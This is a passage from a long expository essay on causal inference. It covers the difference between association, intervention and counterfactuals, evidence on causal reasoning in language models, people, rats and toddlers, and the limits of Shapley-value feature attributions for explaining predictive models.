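| Doctors prescribe the drug because of hypertension | 0.25 | 0.40 |
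| Hypertension is a side effect of the drug, and no confounder affects who takes it | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| The drug is inert, and whatever leads doctors to prescribe it also affects survival | 0.442 | 0.442 |

In the side-effect story, adjusting for hypertension would be a mistake because it would remove part of the drug's effect. The raw comparison is then correct, and the drug more than doubles the chance of survival. The story of the inert drug comes from Bareinboim and colleagues, who replace the drug in the survival equation with the factors that determine the prescription. An analyst who adjusted for hypertension here would report that an inert drug kills 150 patients in 1,000.

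The dates in the patients' files may rule out the side-effect story, if the hypertension came first. The drug could still be inert, because the order of events would be the same as in the original story. Ruling that out requires knowing how doctors decide who gets the drug, or running a trial.

A correct diagram can also fail to determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which a treatment affects recovery and an unrecorded factor influences both. The models share a diagram and produce the same records, in which 1/4 of the treated recover. If everyone took the treatment, 5/8 would recover in one model and 1/4 in the other. The do-calculus yields no formula in this case, so the analyst at least learns that the diagram and records don't settle the answer.

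The more a diagram is taken to assert, the more questions it can answer, but the harder it is to refute. Yang and Bareinboim use a diagram in which diet affects both body mass index and cholesterol, which are otherwise unconnected. As a first-rung claim, it implies that among people on the same diet, body mass index gives no information about cholesterol, which a survey can test. As a second-rung claim, it also implies that people assigned to a diet by an experimenter will have the same results as people who chose it, which a trial can test. As a third-rung claim, it implies that the pair of values a person's body mass index would take under two diets is independent of the pair their cholesterol would take. No experiment can test that, because nobody can be on both diets at once.

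### Whether real systems are typical

A result about "almost all models" need not apply to almost all the systems that scientists study, because nobody drew those systems at random. Engineers build machines to be deterministic, and natural mechanisms may be simple in ways that a random draw would never produce. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that critics fault arguments of this type for depending on the chosen measure, and that one "small" set of models may be easier to dismiss than another.

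Researchers who try to learn a causal diagram from data often assume faithfulness, which excludes effects that cancel out exactly. Violations have measure zero, as collapses do, but they can still occur in everyday systems. A thermostat is designed to cancel the effect of the weather on room temperature, and living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways.

Ibeling and Icard's second theorem does not rely on probabilities over models. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis approaches certainty if it is true and stays below a fixed limit if it is false. They prove that no assumption strong enough to let researchers infer arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments is verifiable, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. The case of an output that copies its input gives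 an idea of why. However many successful trials an engineer has run, a device that inverts its input once in some much larger number of trials would probably have passed them all.

So the objection is right that the theorem does not show how common exceptions are in practice. But someone who believes a system is an exception needs a reason that does not come from the data alone. People often have such a reason for software because they wrote it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for language models all three rungs give the same probabilities, provided one conditions only on the variable at the start of the causal chain, such as the prompt. This does not contradict the result that observations never suffice, since the argument also relies on knowledge of how the software works. The three questions still differ in meaning even where their answers have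 the same form.

### Language models and causal questions

Language models pose a different challenge when the questions are about the world outside the software. Developers first train them to predict the next word in existing text, which is a first-rung task. Yet these models answer questions about what a drug would do or what would have happened if a soldier had not fired. In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that machine learning was still on the first rung.

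Five years later, Pearl said he had changed his mind in an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on their captain's signal would have lived if one of them had not fired. ChatGPT first warned about the danger of shooting people, but after more prompting it explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl graded the answer A+. He said that he had overlooked the possibility that training text itself contains causal information, and that the ladder's restrictions no longer held. He added that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start again with a problem of the same structure about inoculations.

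Pearl conceded more than he had to. The theorem concerns what follows from records of treatment and survival, and it still holds for them. A sentence reporting that 25 per cent of patients in a trial survived with a drug, and 40 per cent without it, is a different kind of data. The training program processes it as a string of words that tend to occur together, but it reports the result of an intervention that someone else has already carried out. Texts also contain plans, actions and their results, and a contributor to the forum discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that a program can pick up causal knowledge by imitating them. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of artificial intelligence but that structural causal models keep their theoretical value. That seems correct,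 since without structural causal models it would be hard to say what language models have got right.

It is less clear whether a language model can work out the answer to a causal question that no text has answered. *RAudit* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether these systems understand causes or are "causal parrots" that repeat memorised patterns. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) sides with the sceptics, arguing that models train on questions about the world as it is, so they learn only the factual part of the full range of outcomes and are weak when a question changes the premise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary text, from accident reports to novels, is full of changed premises.

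The most widely used test is CLadder, which has about 10,000 problems covering all three rungs. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), each problem comes with a causal diagram and the necessary probabilities, and the correct answer is the result of a formal causal calculation. The drug example would make a typical problem, in which a model would be given the arrows and the survival rates for patients with and without hypertension and would have to calculate 0.25 and 0.40. A model that succeeds has shown that it can apply a method to assumptions supplied by the question, which is consistent with the theorem.

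*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises the results up to early 2026. Leading models were close to perfect on CLadder's questions about associations. Between 2024 and 2026, models that reason at length before answering narrowed the gap on interventions but remained weak on counterfactuals. Accuracy fell sharply when testers renamed the variables or used unfamiliar diagrams, which the paper takes as a sign that the models complete causal-sounding text without truly reasoning about causes. Renaming is a good test because it leaves the calculation unchanged. But people also reason better about familiar situations than about abstract symbols, so a drop in accuracy shows that the skill is unreliable but doesn't show that it is absent.

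Results on philosophers' puzzle cases are more favourable. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used diagrams of connected neurons, which philosophers use to study cases like that of the backup assassin. On one set of nine diagrams, 20 of 25 answers were correct, and rewording the questions changed few answers. The test was small, and much has been published on such puzzles.

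A newer benchmark asks broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave 220 of them to six models. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.6 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The questions have no single correct answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. It broke each answer into causal links, checked whether the answer's text supported them, and marked the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. The scores therefore measure how complete and coherent an explanation is, not how often a model is right about what would have happened.

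None of these results isolates the effect of learning passively from text. Developers now also train leading models by trial and error, so the models learn from the results of their own actions too. In the 2023 interview, Pearl placed this kind of training at level "one and three-fourths" because it teaches a program about moves it has tried, but the program needs a causal model to learn about untried moves or new combinations. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that research has paid too little attention to interventions and counterfactuals, and that benchmarks still fall far short of practical needs.

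The evidence suggests that language models can reason causally to a limited extent. They can report what others have found by experiment, and they can often carry out a causal calculation when given the assumptions, though in tests so far they were less reliable on counterfactuals and unfamiliar material. Even a highly skilled model would still need those assumptions. Given only the drug records, a capable model could set out all three causal stories and calculate what each implies. To choose among them, the model, like a statistician, would need to know how the doctors made their decisions.

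## Why associational answers are easier to get

A clerk can find out that 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived by picking out the 290 who took it from the file and counting the survivors. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes the general procedure as filtering the data and then computing a statistic. Finding out how the doctors chose whom to treat requires interviewing them or sitting in on their consultations. The count is plainly easier, but "easier" could mean that it costs less, takes less thought or rests on fewer assumptions. The three usually go together, so telling them apart requires unusual cases.

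### Records and trials

Hospitals, shops and tax offices keep records for their own purposes, so an analyst looking for an association often gets the data for almost nothing. A trial has to be set up specially. Researchers would need about 150 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the drug lowers survival from 0.40 to 0.25, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also have to give one group a drug that kills more people than it saves.

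Some experiments would be unethical, such as sending a random half of young men to war to measure how military service affects their later earnings. Joshua Angrist could estimate this effect in 1990 only because the US government had drafted men for Vietnam by lottery. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) uses his study to show how a lottery can take the place of an experiment by disconnecting service from its usual causes, such as family background.

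*Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* points out that a correlation requires only enough paired observations. To predict the effect of an intervention without an experiment or a natural experiment, such as a lottery, the analyst also needs a causal diagram, and colleagues can dispute every arrow in it. The 0.74 doesn't depend on which diagram is right, because it is correct in all three of the causal stories that fit the drug records. The analyst still has to assume that the records are accurate and, if she uses them to predict, that new patients will resemble the old ones.

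Filtering is so convenient that people use it for questions it cannot answer. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* gives an example from cancer research. Someone has a model of how tumours collect mutations and wants to know what would happen if a treatment prevented gene C from mutating. Deleting every tumour type with a mutated C and rescaling the rest to 100 per cent only gives the make-up of tumours in which C happens not to have mutated, and these may differ in other ways from tumours with a mutated C.

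### Marking the answers

Anyone can also check an association on new records. Suppose the hospital sets aside the files of another 1,000 patients, whom doctors treated in the ordinary way, and asks three forecasters for each patient's chance of survival. It scores each forecaster by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0, so a lower score is better.

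| Basis of the forecast | If the patient took the drug | If not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association in the old records | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.210 |
| Overall survival rate | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.247 |
| True results of the official's two orders | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.285 |

The forecaster who knows exactly what the drug does to the population comes last, behind one who ignores the drug altogether. The scoring is correct. The held-out patients come from ordinary practice, where taking the drug is a sign of resistance, so the forecaster who uses that sign best scores highest. Developers of predictive models can try thousands of formulas and keep the one with the lowest error, but this procedure selects for good associations and may discard correct causal figures.

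A trial would reverse the ranking of the first and last forecasters, so interventional forecasts can be scored too, but this requires running a trial. Counterfactual claims about single patients usually can't be tested this way, because no record shows what would have happened under the other treatment.

### Twenty drugs at once

Suppose there are 20 drugs and each patient either takes or doesn't take each one. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so a trial with only ten patients per combination would need more than ten million people. If the experimenter can also leave some drugs to the doctors' choice, each drug has three options (give it, withhold it, leave it alone) and the number of different experiments rises to 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. *Causal effects in microbiomes using interventional calculus* points out that experimental data answer questions only about the values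 the experimenter set. By contrast, an analyst can use a single set of records to answer every What-question about the 20 drugs by filtering it differently each time.

But records are limited too. A file of 1,000 patients can contain at most 1,000 of the possible drug combinations, less than a tenth of one per cent. An insurer may not mind, because it only has to price the combinations that doctors commonly prescribe. But finding the full pattern of associations takes millions of records, while a trial of 300 patients is enough to test one drug, so the interventional answer needs far less data here.

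Assumptions reduce both the number of drug combinations to test and the number of probabilities needed to describe associations. If the drugs' effects add up, an experimenter needs to test only 21 combinations, one with no drugs and one for each drug alone, though this would miss any danger from combining two drugs that are safe alone. Describing all the associations among 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 probabilities. Causal knowledge can make even this first-rung question easier to answer, because 39 probabilities are enough if the variables form a causal chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before.

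How hard it is to intervene depends on the system under study, and for a small program it may take almost no effort. If a lending model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and can process 1,000 applications a second, a clerk can run every possible combination in under 18 minutes. Learning which inputs go with which decisions among real applicants can be harder, because the clerk needs a sample of real applications, which the bank may refuse to release. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, however, running every combination would take about 40 trillion years, even at a billion runs a second.

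### Students and chimpanzees

Perhaps associations are also easier because the mind collects them by default and has to make an effort to think about causes. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) tested whether people who have only observed a system can predict the result of intervening in it.

In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the other half learned that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Everyone then studied the same list of 20 animals. All three substances were high in eight animals and normal in another eight, and the remaining four had mixed levels. The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have high xanthan.

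| What happens to sonin in the new animals | Pixin causes both: correct | Students' mean | Chain from sonin: correct | Students' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor finds it high | 16 | 14.8 | 16 | 13.7 |
| A doctor finds it normal | 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| A doctor raises it | 10 | 9.0 | 16 | 14.0 |
| A doctor lowers it | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.1 |

If pixin causes both substances, injecting sonin does not affect xanthan, so about half the animals should have high xanthan with or without the injection. The students' mean estimate of 9.0 is close to that, although they had seen no interventions and the list contained no such pattern. The students who had read about a chain gave much higher estimates for the same injection. If students had stored only the associations, the two groups should have given similar estimates, because their lists were identical.

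The one large error is the students' mean of 6.3, which lies between the correct 10 and the 4 that fits mere observation. An experiment about dogs with stomach trouble and antibodies, two effects of one infection, produced the same kind of error. When a drug cured the stomach trouble, the correct number of dogs with antibodies was 15, but the students' mean was 9.0. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some students answered as if a vet had merely found the dogs healthy. They conclude that predictions about interventions seemed harder, and add that these take more computation because one must first alter the causal model. In the chain, where intervening and observing have the same answer, the students did equally well on both, so intervention is harder to think about when its result conflicts with what one has seen.

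The students also had a large advantage because the first page of the booklet gave them the causal diagram, and discovering the structure from observations alone is much harder. Waldmann and Hagmayer cite work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which people could infer the structure to some degree by watching, and did somewhat better, though far from perfectly, when they could intervene.

Later evidence mostly supports the 2005 result. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from their survey that people broadly respect the difference between seeing and doing, but tend to adjust their judgments less than they should. However, Kelley and Athy (2009), at a US Army laboratory, found that participants' causal judgments followed the correlations in observation tasks and not the probabilities in intervention tasks.

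### Causes where nobody asked for them

People often bring causes into pure What-questions and answer them less well as a result. If association were the mind's default, these are the questions they should answer best. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked which is more likely to have blue eyes, the daughter of a blue-eyed mother or the mother of a blue-eyed girl. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. The overwhelming majority chose the daughter, apparently because that inference runs from cause to effect.

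A causal story can also help people answer a What-question. People who estimate the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram tend to neglect how rare the disease is. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people neglect this less when the problem explains that harmless cysts cause the false alarms. People can also jump from an association to a causal conclusion with too little thought, as when a firm advertises every December and its managers credit the campaign for its Christmas sales.

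Asking about interventions can even be a better way to find out what someone knows. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, participants considered an object's parts and their functions. They distinguished true causal links from false ones better when asked how a change in one part would affect another than when asked to draw the links as arrows, but they were also more inclined to report a link.

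### A rat that presses a lever

Experiments on rats, which cannot read diagrams, can test whether animals learn more than associations without instruction. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) trained 32 rats and included 23 in the analysis. On some trials a signal such as a light came before a tone, and on others the same signal came before sugar water. A separate noise accompanied the sugar water.

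The experimenters then put a lever in the box. For some rats, each press produced the tone, which also sounded in a neighbouring box regardless of what the rat there was doing. Rats that heard the tone without producing it poked their noses into the feeder more often than rats that had produced it themselves. There was no such difference with the noise. The proposed explanation is that the rats treated the light as a common cause of tone and food. A tone the rat did not produce suggests that the light has been on and food is due, but a tone it has just produced is no evidence of either.

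Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated the finding and gave the simpler explanation that a rat busy with the lever is not at the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, partly because rats that produced the noise still visited the feeder. But Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, found that pressing a new lever reduced feeder visits just as much after training in which the tone came before the light, where the causal account predicts no reduction. The effect disappeared once the lever was familiar.

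Finer measurements suggest that both explanations may be wrong. In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) repeated the central result with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour continuously. Nosing at the feeder peaked before the rats touched the lever and then fell, and the pattern was similar in rats whose presses produced no tone. They conclude that grabbing a lever is one step in a hungry rat's normal feeding sequence. Critics and defenders of the causal account later studied a related effect together in *Beyond the information (not) given* (Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues, 2024), and they report that their experiments do not settle whether rats use associations or causal models. The reduction in feeder visits is real, but it is weak evidence that rats distinguish seeing from doing.

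### Toddlers who predict but do not act

The best evidence that prediction comes first is from small children. In *Just do it?* (Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, 2010), toddlers of about two watched a block slide, apparently by itself, into a base, and a toy plane then lit up and spun. Of 18 toddlers, 16 learned to look towards the plane when the block reached the base. The experimenter then handed over the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" None of the 16 pushed it to the base during a minute of play, while 10 of 16 children of about four did. After prompting, 14 toddlers pushed the block to the base, but none of them looked to see whether the plane would start.

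These toddlers had learned the association but did not use it to act. But when the experimenter seemed to push the block by hand, 13 of 16 toddlers later moved it themselves and looked expectantly at the plane. When the block moved by itself but an adult described the events in causal words, 18 of 32 did the same, compared with 1 of 16 who heard a description without such words. Toddlers therefore learn easily from what people do, but find it hard to see that they might be able to cause an event that they have seen happen without an agent.

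Some causal expectations appear early in infancy. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022) report in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* that by three months, infants show surprise if an object changes when a person reaches for it without touching it. Babies also drop, shake and bang things long before they can understand a table of frequencies. Association may come first for some events, but it does not come first in general.

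### Fewer assumptions

In all these cases, an association rests on fewer assumptions about causes than an interventionist or counterfactual answer does. The students could predict the effect of an injection because someone had given them the diagram. Researchers who run a trial have to know that a coin flip assigned the patients, not a worried doctor. Even the clerk who edits an income field has to know that the edit changes nothing else in the application. In software this knowledge is so easy to get that people hardly notice they are using it. Associations don't reliably take less work or thought, though, because a small program is easy to experiment on and people slip into causal thinking unasked.

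## Scores for the inputs of a predictive model

Anyone who can run a lending model can find out what it returns for any application, but a rejected applicant usually wants a shorter answer than a table of test runs. A common short answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as −0.3 for income and +0.1 for years in the job. The best-known scores of this kind are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. They come in two versions, one based on a What-question and the other on an intervention, and the two can give different scores for the same model and applicant.

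### Averaging over orders

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has a job and no other debts. Half of all applicants have a job and half, independently, have no debts, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the output is 1, and the difference of 0.75 must be divided between the two inputs. If we learn about the job first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning about the debts then raises it to 1. The job's share is therefore 0.25 and the debts' share is 0.5. If we learn about the debts first, the shares are reversed. Shapley's solution averages the shares over both orders, which gives each input 0.375.

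Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the general formula, for n inputs, as

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)].

Here R runs over the n! orders in which the inputs can arrive, S_R is the set of inputs that arrive before input i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. In each order, the contributions add up to the actual output minus the average output, so the scores do too. Only this division satisfies a certain short list of fairness conditions.

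The difficulty is in defining v(S). A lending model can't run with the income field empty, so one has to decide how to handle the missing inputs.

- Conditional Shapley values use the average output among people who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Interventional Shapley values hold the known inputs at the applicant's values and fill in the rest from people drawn at random, whether or not those people resemble the applicant: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

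The first average answers a What-question, and one could estimate it from enough records of past inputs and outputs without running the model. The second requires setting inputs and running the model on the result. In the bank example the two versions agree because having a job and having debts are independent.

### Two coins that always match

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a program that has two inputs and returns the first one, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the case (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

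| Known inputs | Conditional average output | Interventional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, the first coin added raises the average from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, because anyone who sees one coin knows the other. Each input therefore gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the interventional version, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ a fair coin, so x₂ contributes nothing in either order. The scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

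This can happen even when the match is imperfect, as with the coins in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). If the coins match in 90 per cent of cases, the conditional scores are 0.3 and 0.2, and the interventional scores are still 0.5 and 0.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. A clerk can edit one field without changing the others, so E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the model's output, equals E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not how income and debt affect each other in the world.

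Both versions are in use, often under the same name, so a chart labelled "Shapley values" may show either. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the popular software package SHAP in 2017, defined its scores by conditional averages but approximated them by filling in missing inputs independently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that SHAP uses the interventional version by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

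### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, defend both versions for different purposes, describing interventional scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data".

Their example for the first is a lender. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub records to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, because for a linear model the interventional score of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the result changes when the average replaces the input.

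Their example for the second is finding genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a group of correlated ones and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. But another linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, also did better than the Lasso, even with interventional scores. So some of the advantage comes from not relying on an arbitrary choice among correlated genes. A biologist would still have to test the candidates in the laboratory.

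Conditional scores can also reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a conditional score because it correlates with inputs that the model uses. Similarly, a bank could check whether its model's outputs correlate with an applicant's sex after the bank has removed sex from the form. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation would show that too.

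*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further than Janzing and colleagues and rejects conditional scores whenever inputs correlate, arguing that they equate correlation with causation. That is a good objection to reading 0.25 as the effect of changing x₂, but not to using conditional scores to find out how informative x₂ is about the output.

The phrase "true to the data" can still mislead, because such scores need not reflect what causes what in the target system. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

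G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25), Y is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients with diabetes, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Suppose the reading is 135. Without knowing about the breakfast, one should put the chance of diabetes at 37 per cent. If C was 85, the breakfast accounts for much of the reading and the chance drops to 3 per cent. The conditional Shapley values for this patient are +0.05 for glucose and −0.17 for carbohydrate, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

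Switching to interventional scores would not remove this impression. A good model of diabetes should return a lower probability when someone types in a larger breakfast, so a negative score would describe the model correctly, but it would be a mistake to apply that score to the patient. Martin and Haufe instead use a causal diagram of the target system and treat the other inputs as set by intervention in that system. If someone injects glucose until the reading is 135, the reading is no longer a sign of diabetes. There is then no evidence of diabetes for the breakfast to explain away, so carbohydrate gets a score of 0. This method requires the diagram, and in this example the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

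### Applicants who could not exist

Filling in inputs independently can produce impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Interventional scores depend on what the model returns for such cases, which its developers may never have checked. With the matching coins, a program that returns x₁, one that returns x₂ and one that returns their product give the same output on every pair that occurs, but their interventional scores for (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). A fourth program that returns 4 for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and the same output as the others on matching pairs has scores of 1.25 and −0.75 for (1, 1). A developer could therefore hide the role of an input by changing what the model returns for cases that never occur.

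In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that when two inputs are always equal, interventional scores for a broad class of step functions do not restrict what the function predicts for any other real case. Still, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves on hypothetical cases outside the range of real data. A typing error or a fraudulent application could produce such a case.

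Conditional scores avoid impossible cases but are hard to estimate, because they require the distribution of the missing inputs given every possible set of known ones. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi show that conditional scores are also very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two people in a file share an income or a phone number. Conditioning on either leaves only the applicant, so the average output is the applicant's own. If the scores are calculated directly from the file, the phone number then gets the same score as the income.

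Even a score of zero can mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates the senses in which an input can be irrelevant. In the coin example, x₂ is irrelevant in the sense that changing it never changes the output, though its value still reveals the output. In another sense, an input is irrelevant if the output can be predicted equally well without it. Both coins are then irrelevant, because either one is enough to predict the output, even though the program computes the output from x₁.

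### The impossibility theorem

The lender in Chen and colleagues' experiment used a linear model. For more flexible models, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores of this kind, if they meet two conditions, may not show how the output responds to a change in an input.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline, such as past applicants.
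- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet the two conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. Conditional Shapley values fail the linearity condition when inputs correlate, as in the coin example, where x₂ gets a score of 0.25 from a function that contributes nothing.

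The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For any model in the class, there must be others that behave the same way near the applicant's value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this requirement. Some baseline cases must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the applicant's value, which is almost always true.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the model's only input is income. Past applicants earned 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand, in equal numbers, and the new applicant earns 30 thousand. By completeness, the score for income must equal the model's output at 30 thousand minus its average output over the past applicants.

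| Income (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Average | Score at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The output is the chance of approval. Earning more would raise the applicant's chance under model A and lower it under model B, while under model C a change of 10 thousand either way makes no difference. The score is 0.20 in all three. The proof generalises this construction by fixing any behaviour near the applicant and then adjusting the model far away until the average, and so the score, takes any desired value. With several inputs, linearity makes it possible to do this for each input separately.

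To say how bad this is, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis, for example that a higher income raises the output, against the alternative that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Someone who never looks at the scores and rejects the hypothesis three times in ten has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two always add up to 1 for such a person. The theorem is that for any rule based on the scores,

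specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both quantities for the model on which the rule does worst, so the theorem doesn't show how often the rule fails on models that people actually train. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the score and the slope have different signs between a quarter and half of the time for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is random.

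Their experiments used five tabular data sets, including credit approvals and wines, and three image data sets. They trained ten neural networks on each and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by varying the input by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the slope at the input itself sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

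The researchers recommend instead changing the input and running the model again, which is also how they found the true answers. They give a formula for how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one input can move the output by at least 1 per cent. If it can, the chance of detecting this after n runs at random points is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs are enough for 92 per cent, and there are no false alarms. For ten inputs that may all change together, a similar result takes about 20,000 runs. This method needs little computation for a small lending model but a lot for a large network that takes in thousands of pixels, unless one tests only the few changes that matter.

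### Replies and later results

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the three models in the table deserve the same score. In each, the applicant's income puts the output 0.20 above what a randomly drawn income would give. That is a correct interventional statement about the model, and it answers the question of why the model gave this output rather than the average one. It is wrong only as an answer to what a raise would do. This reply is sound, but people do use the scores to judge what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

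Other researchers have questioned the conditions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive and prove that completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused inputs together force any method to give nearly the same result on an almost linear model: the slope times the distance from the baseline. They keep linearity and drop completeness. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) instead criticizes linearity, because it lets very different models share the same Shapley values. As a result, the scores don't show which order of adding inputs would raise the output quickly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear. Only the ranking of its scores matters, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem therefore does not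 apply to this method, and how well it predicts the effect of a change remains an open question.

According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the fault lies in the usual choice of v(S), not in Shapley's formula, and a v(S) based on logic would repair it. This fits the coin example, where the formula stayed the same and only the choice of v(S) changed the result.

Günther and colleagues attribute the problem to the complexity of the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the applicant's own prediction doesn't already rule out. Interventional Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can put any number of other applicants in tiny boxes of their own and return any prediction there without changing the scores. A tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits has at most eight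 boxes, and the scores become informative if the user knows this limit. The same holds for slopes and for the weaker form of explanations naming a change that would flip the decision, so switching methods doesn't avoid the problem. A bank could help more by also telling applicants how simple or stable its model is.

Retraining a model can also change the scores. With two matching coins, training may arbitrarily produce a model that uses x₁ or one that uses x₂, and the interventional scores depend on which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies this problem for correlated inputs such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining with a different random seed could flip the order of importance, and 68 per cent of 77 public data sets showed such instability. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brought the flips below 1 per cent, but produced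 ties between interchangeable inputs. The average suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but an applicant rejected by one particular model needs the scores for that model, even if a different random seed would have changed them.

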